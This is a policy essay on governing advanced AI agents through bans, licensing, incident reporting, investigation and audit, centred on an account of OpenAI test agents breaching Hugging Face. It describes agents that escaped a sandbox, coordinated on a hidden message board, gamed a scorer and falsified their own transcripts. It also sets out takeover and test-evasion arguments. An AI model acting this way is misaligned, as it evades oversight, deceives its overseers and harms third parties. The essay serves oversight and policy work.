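# Institutions to contain the risks of advanced AI agents beyond licensing: reporting, investigation, audit, monitoring and international oversight

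## Why rules about AI agents need institutions around them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly defines agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with "scaffolding", software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Agency is a matter of degree. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET at Georgetown University, ranks an AI that could run a company without human intervention as more agentic than a personal assistant. Any law about agents has to draw a line somewhere on that scale.

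Researchers and lawmakers have proposed either banning the most capable AI agents or licensing them, so that developers may build or release a system only with an authority's prior permission. Either rule needs other institutions to work, because an authority does not learn who is building what, why agents fail, or whether a developer's safety claims are true just by granting or refusing permission. The main candidates are incident reporting, investigation, outside audit, monitoring and international oversight.

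### The case against building long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (Science, 5 April 2024), makes an influential argument for a ban. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward after it acts, and training makes the actions that bring more reward more likely.

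Cohen summarised the argument in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. A very advanced reinforcement learner is likely to be very good at maximising reward, and truly maximising reward requires removing whatever could interrupt it. People could interrupt it by withholding the reward or switching the machine off, so an agent that had the opportunity to remove them from control would probably do so.

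The longer version, from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, depends on several assumptions, and a reader who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which of them fails:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
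- Experimenting with that channel is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

Given all of these, Cohen expects the agent to take control and set its reward to the maximum. It would then keep using energy to lower the chance of an interruption, since that chance never reaches zero. Human extinction would be a likely side effect.

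The argument depends heavily on the assumption about tampering. Cohen accepts that this assumption describes people badly, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose. He thinks it describes capable reinforcement learners well, because such an agent succeeds in a complicated world by searching open-mindedly for whatever brings reward. This is reasoning from incentives, and its strength depends on how closely the agents produced by real training match that description.

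It also exempts a good deal of AI. Cohen excludes systems that purely imitate people, because their output advances a goal about as well as the imitated human would, however much computation they use. In 2024 he called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning. He has also proposed a reinforcement learner that he considers containable. It works with one person in a sealed room, and its reward counts only until the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. But such an agent cannot interact with the economy quickly, and a business would be unlikely to choose it voluntarily.

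Cohen also concedes that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or beneficial. But he claims that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control and would not do so.

### Why a safety test may not settle the matter

A regulator would normally settle such a question with a test, but Cohen and colleagues argue that testing sufficiently capable agents is "unlikely to uncover these dangerous tendencies". To find out whether an agent would escape, a tester has to give it a chance to. If the chance is real, the agent may take it, and a test can do harm outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. A capable agent may recognise a fake chance as a test, and if developers will release it only if it passes, it has a strong reason to behave well until it is released.

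Kraus asked whether testers could trick the agent with a simulation. Cohen answered that this would work until some agent recognized the simulation. Testers would get no warning from years of published successes with weaker agents, because those successes depended on an inability to recognize simulations that later agents would not share.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adds the related case of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer has released it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (final version in Science, May 2024), observe that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a slightly different setting or an enhancement after training may bring out what the test missed. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell are among that paper's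 25 authors and also co-wrote the article with Cohen, so the agreement between the two is only partly independent.

The argument applies only to behavioural tests of agents that can tell a test from real use, so regulators can still learn from tests of weaker agents. A method that read an agent's tendencies from its inner workings might avoid the dilemma, though Bengio and colleagues list developing one as an unsolved research problem.

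### What the proposal contains

Cohen and colleagues propose that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and that the resources needed to build them be strictly controlled. Osogami quotes a passage in which they would have regulators treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources for it to potentially show the dangerous capabilities. He points out that they do not say how much is enough. The only specific criterion he finds in the article is training compute, the number of operations a computer performs in training the model. A library database's summary of the article also lists mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development.

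This is a prohibition. Unlike a licensing system, it gives the authority no permission to grant, and no applicant could currently show that its agent was safe. Cohen told Kraus that governments should relax the rule once science offers a way to be confident about such agents. The ban would then become a licence with a very demanding condition. In the same interview, he said that export controls on hardware and more openness about large companies' safety tests might help in the meantime.

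Guidance for developers repeats the warning but does not adopt the ban. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes in full the sentence about not permitting such agents, presents it as a warning to take seriously, and then advises the companies that build them to use "great caution".

### Can a law define what no test can find?

For any ban or licence to work, lawmakers must be able to define the systems it covers, someone must be able to notice when a developer is building one and check the developer's claims about it, and other countries must not undercut the rule. The need for a definition raises an objection to Cohen's plan. If no test can show which agents would escape control, it is hard to see how a statute could define them.

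When Kraus pressed Cohen on where to draw the boundary, Cohen replied that proxies would be enough. Legislators would define a long-term planning agent in law, list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the resources and kind of training that produce those capabilities. Below some amount of compute, a regulator could be confident that no agent posed a real risk and leave it alone. Cohen called compute a crude measure, was unsure what the threshold should be, and accepted that the rule would catch some harmless systems.

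An agent can adapt to a test of its behaviour, but it cannot behave well to lower the count of operations used to train it. That count depends on the developer's hardware and records, though the developer can misreport it. A common estimate, given by Osogami, is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

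The weakness is that some dangerous agents fall below the threshold. Osogami, of IBM Research in Tokyo, argues that much of the reasoning ability of newer agents comes from inference compute, the computing power an agent uses while working. Counting inference compute as well would not solve the problem. Researchers know far less about how risk grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several people can run copies of one agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, so it is unclear where a run ends. An agent that keeps learning can also turn a long search into a single quick step, after which the same ability takes very little compute.

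He would regulate the length of autonomous operation instead. If experience shows that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low existential risk, agents may take *T* actions in a row before a human has to step in. Further experience may justify a longer limit. Only some actions need to count toward the limit, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people. Before release, a developer would file with an authority the set of actions the agent may take, the limit and how the developer measures it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

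Osogami's plan to limit an agent's actions is attractive because actions are easier to observe than the agent's intentions or the state of the world around it. But the developer chooses which actions count towards the limit, and a developer who wants a useful product has reason to be lenient. Each extension of the limit also relies on a record of good behaviour, which an agent waiting for a chance to do harm would produce too. Osogami presents the plan as a baseline for research. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance, and he leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit. His rule would still need an authority to examine the filings and someone to discover breaches.

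American lawmakers have met the same difficulty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second part of the definition resembles Cohen's category and is just as hard to test for. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill instead uses training computation as a proxy, pausing systems that developers train with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could move the threshold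 for "advanced" AI as the technology changes.

The vocabulary has meanwhile become confusing. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* explains that the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including machine-based systems that only make predictions or recommendations. Researchers use the word for a theoretical AI that surpasses people in every domain. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, the administration's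 "super intelligence" means something different from the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

### Permission without the rest

The United States has already had a brief experience of something like licensing. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed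 written support for the concern.

Eighteen days later the department lifted the controls. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the interval as work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), his letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and tell it about malicious activity. So checking and reporting became terms of a settlement with one company, after the government had stopped the product. The episode shows that a government can halt a model quickly, but it is poor evidence that the decision was right, since these accounts include no public technical finding to support either the original concern or the approval.

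Later proposals include more means of enforcement. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, which was still in committee in early November 2026, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them, and the new department could inspect them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, companies could instead release models without permission, and only a federal judge could suspend one, at the Commerce Department's request. The threat would have to be imminent and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or severe injuries. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, which is a reason for caution about how high that threshold is. The draft also depends more on outside information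 than a licence does, because the government has to learn of the danger before it can ask a judge to suspend a model.

### The jobs left over

If a ban or licence is to work, then, somebody has to do at least five jobs that the rule itself does not do:

- Noticing. Someone must learn that a developer is training a regulated agent, or that an agent already in use has gone beyond its instructions.
- Learning from failure. If tests before release can mislead, accidents and near misses become some of the best evidence about how agents behave, provided that someone collects and explains them.
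- Checking. Someone outside the company must be able to compare its safety claims with its models and records.
- Stopping. An authority needs the legal power and the practical means to halt training or withdraw an agent in time.
- Coordinating. States must share warnings and have some assurance that a rival is not building what they forbid at home. Cohen's suggestions to Kraus were to restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources or to sign treaties and verify compliance, and one draft treaty would do this by controlling chips.

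Parts of this list are several years old. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed registration and reporting requirements alongside safety standards and ways of securing compliance. Bengio and colleagues went further, asking governments to require registration of key information on frontier systems throughout their life cycle, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They also wanted outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, with the right to examine a model's inner workings and train it further for tests.

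They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers. A developer would have to present a safety case, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer's plans keep risk within limits the government sets. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the autonomy of AI in key roles in society, or halt work until protections exist. Licensing is therefore one of several powers in their plan, and it depends on the flow of information described above.

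Much of this remains unsettled. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a July 2026 survey of research priorities, still includes ecosystem monitoring, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. In their 2023 list, Bengio and colleagues propose that companies report incidents to a regulator, but they don't name a body to establish why an incident happened.

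## The Hugging Face breach and who investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No specialised public body existed to find out why. OpenAI chose outside investigators and agreed with them on what they would examine. The case therefore shows what a voluntary inquiry can and cannot establish about a failure of AI agents.

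### The breach

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It also turns off some safeguards against hacking to measure a model's full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

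According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs needed files they could not reach. They started leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through that service, and around the same time a team inside OpenAI observed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June responders following up an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the package service had gone down, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

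Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders handling incidents did not know at the time about the agents' message board or how much it mattered.

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended to keep these agents isolated from one another. On 10 July agents found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the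 attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI reports that by then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

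Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security staff began looking into strange activity on their own network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

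The victim detected the intrusion first, and the developer did not recognise that its own agents were involved until a week after the attack ended.

### The terms of the inquiry

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the incident and that lawmakers had proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models. Demands for an outside investigation also came quickly. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) called for a congressional investigation, and a letter dated 30 July and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the administration for a thorough inquiry "supported by independent auditors".

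By that date OpenAI had arranged for CrowdStrike, a security company it had retained to assist its lawyers, to check key findings about what happened on the networks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked two research organisations to analyse the incident: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the analysis.

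The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, but the agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

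The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. Under these terms, the outside investigators had no mandate to ask why OpenAI had let the tests resume on 7 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of that decision, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm.

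Within those limits, their access was good, and it improved. They first had two days on OpenAI's premises. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of everything an agent did, including the reasoning it wrote out along the way) and received about 200 more on request. After the two days, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August. During that visit, they traced a sample of messages to their senders and found that their transcripts probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it.

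OpenAI then invited the investigators a third time, on 15 August, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. The agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

The investigators discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended on schedule.

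Two further terms affect how independent the work was. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They were free from the outset to describe the scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The investigators could disclose that they disagreed with a redaction. They state in the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI did limit verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model.

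### What the agents were after

An agent's "motive" here means the aim that appears in its written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as specified. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

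So the agents already had the answers and were looking for a way to make it appear that they had earned them honestly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were searching for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

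This corrected the first public explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 29 July, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In the same article, Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". To prevent a similar breach, a developer that believed the first explanation would hide its answer keys better, but that would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to fool the grader.

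The investigators also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it had done. Every case they saw was a small experiment, and whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with transcripts, it was to deceive the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were aimed at outsiders. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* goes further than these findings by describing the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

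### What the investigators could not establish

Some of the gaps came from limits in the evidence. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main research model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either, so the investigators could not rerun it to see how it would behave under changed conditions. The agents may also have interfered with the records. OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the system to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that any tampering altered their data much, but they cannot rule it out.

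A more awkward limitation is that the three investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for them to read, often millions of tokens each. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were summarising. The first summary of the disguised code change, for example, did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

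This weakens some conclusions more than others. The count of participants and the order of events are based on many records that the investigators could partly check against one another. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable, because it depends on a search by a model that tended to interpret other agents charitably.

### Breakouts at other developers

Other developers' agents have also broken into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did. On 30 July, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, about three months after the earliest breach in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing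 it, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Common Dreams cites a breach of a third party by Meta's agents but gives no dates and does not say who discovered it. Testing organisations now also have reason to search their own records, and METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its evaluations that any agent had hacked a third party.

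### The case for a standing investigation body

A Common Dreams article summarises a proposal that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published in The Guardian in September 2026. They point out that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and several attorneys general took an interest, but no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. In a LawAI statement, Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient".

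Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, held a three-day public hearing in the summer, and ended its inquiry with a public meeting about a year after the crash. Its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its statement to Congress (NTSB, 2026).

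Four features of this model bear on the Hugging Face case.

The first is power over evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can issue subpoenas. METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI for each new set of transcripts. When they proposed a broader set on 3 August, OpenAI at first decided to continue with the transcripts they already had, because reconstructing the rest would take too long. OpenAI later supplied most of what they needed, but it could have refused.

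The board also keeps the search for causes separate from blame. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bring enforcement actions, though the NTSB hears appeals against some of them. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, but witnesses still face legal risks.

The board also presents its findings at a public meeting, and the airline or manufacturer does not decide which non-public facts those findings may include. An AI investigator would have to protect more secrets, so Arnold and Llerena suggest statutory protection for some confidential information.

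Finally, the board follows up on its recommendations. When lawmakers drafted a bill in response to the collision, the NTSB (2026) wrote to them that the bill would not carry out many of the board's recommendations, and later gave technical help with a revised version. METR and Redwood had no role in following up, because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside their scope.

Arnold and Llerena would have the new body open investigations only on clear triggers and keep them within the incident. A single agency would have priority, so that a company did not face several inquiries at once. The body could also hire outside experts such as METR. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, supports part of the idea by recommending independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

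### How far the analogy holds

Unlike the wreckage of a crash, the evidence of an AI incident is mostly on the developer's computers, in formats that outsiders need help to read. The METR and Redwood team had unredacted transcripts but still spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers to understand what had happened and how the company had put the data together. A subpoena would not replace that help, and it is of little use if nobody kept the right data. The Hugging Face records had gaps because the agents' containers sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. A duty to preserve specified logs may therefore matter more for AI than the power to demand them later.

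AI investigators could have an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot fly a destroyed aircraft again. If a developer keeps a copy of the model and lets investigators use it under secure conditions, they can run it repeatedly, changing one condition at a time to see what makes the behaviour appear. That would answer some of the questions that the agreement with OpenAI left out. OpenAI's decision to lock the model away was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the inquiry from running a useful experiment.

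Holding the evidence is risky because the transcripts, if stolen, could reveal how a company trains its models and how to break into systems. METR disclosed two attempts by outsiders to break into its systems in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A government body that held the private logs of every major developer would be a more attractive target.

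Skilled investigators are harder to provide than legal authority. The NTSB leads or supports investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents, which gives its staff constant practice. Serious AI incidents are fewer, and the people who can analyse them mostly work for developers or for small organisations that depend on developers' cooperation. A public body would also need a lot of computing power and, preferably, an analysis model that was not involved in the incident. Contracts with several outside groups would help in the first years, but a body that relied on METR for everything would, like METR, need to stay on good terms with the companies.

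The NTSB model has been tried once in computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes an executive order that called for review boards patterned on the NTSB. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board that existed only by executive order could lose its members the same way.

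Even the NTSB can only recommend changes, and a regulator or legislature has to make them binding. After the Washington collision, the board recommended that the FAA require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the accident would not have occurred if the airliner had carried this equipment. The board had urged the same step before, including after a 2019 collision in Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

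### Whether compulsion would cost speed and candour

One argument for voluntary inquiries is speed. OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement eight days after the company disclosed its role, and published four weeks later. The NTSB's inquiry into the Washington collision took a year. AI changes within months, so a finding that takes a year may describe models that nobody uses any more. The comparison is a little unfair to the NTSB, though, because it issued urgent recommendations within about two months, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately.

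The argument from candour is stronger. OpenAI's researchers answered questions while their own investigation was still going on, and the company handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it says it did not redact. Under subpoena, its lawyers would have had reason to supply only what the order required. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

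That admission also counts against the voluntary model, because even honest investigators have a reason to soften what they write if they hope to be invited back. OpenAI's openness is also a weak guide to how other companies would behave, because it came after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Google, which had no such disclosure to respond to, waited until a newspaper contacted it.

The two approaches can be combined. A developer could invite outside researchers in immediately, as OpenAI did, while a public body held the power to widen the investigation, order the preservation of models and logs, and publish over the company's objection. Most inquiries might never need those powers, but their existence would strengthen the researchers' position when they asked for more transcripts.

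An investigation board would depend on others to learn that an incident had happened. An airliner crash is obvious to everyone, but a breakout during a private test may be known only to the developer, if the developer notices it at all. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Unless the law requires companies to report such incidents, a board would have to learn of them from victims and journalists.

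## Incident reporting in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires a company to tell anyone that its AI agents have broken out of a test, as Fischer and Presta noted at the end of November 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report the most serious failures, and federal agencies have asked developers to voluntarily report a much wider range of events. The attack on Hugging Face was too mild to require a report under California's law, and it happened three months before the federal agencies published their guidance.

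### The state laws

California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

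Frontier developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident", but the section on penalties mentions only large developers. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company in that class, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours. They also broadened the circumstances that require a report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a New York developer must report when it reasonably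 believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one has definitely occurred. Under California's wording, a company that is still investigating can say it has not yet discovered an incident.

Illinois followed with SB 315. The enacted law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the engrossed bill, the version that passed its first chamber, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

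| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
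| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports the New York penalties. Private individuals cannot sue under the New York law (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*) or the Illinois law (BillTrack50). California's law lets employees who manage these risks sue a developer that retaliates against them for disclosing a danger. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in California and Illinois must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

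The public will see little of what developers report. California and the engrossed Illinois bill exempt incident reports from public records laws, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and the Illinois bill would require that state's first such report by 1 January 2029. The public can also submit reports in both states, but officials do not have to review those.

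### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

The four clauses of California's definition of a critical safety incident show why officials there did not consider the breach reportable:

1. *Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.* (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private code, but nobody was hurt.
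2. *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things. The breach involved two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evasion of the developer's control. But the published accounts describe no damage close to that scale, and the law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares.
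3. *A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.* OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. *A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.* This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception can require a report before anyone is harmed, and it is the clause that the breach came closest to meeting, because some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI could object that this happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. OpenAI would have a stronger argument under the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying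 to fool an automated scorer, and every case that the investigators saw was a small experiment, so a developer could reasonably deny that the tampering met this condition. The developer also makes that judgement first, because the state learns of the event only if the developer decides that it qualifies.

The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed the outcome. New York dropped an earlier definition, tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and adopted California's (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The engrossed Illinois bill repeats California's four clauses. A 72-hour deadline speeds up reporting without making more events reportable. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

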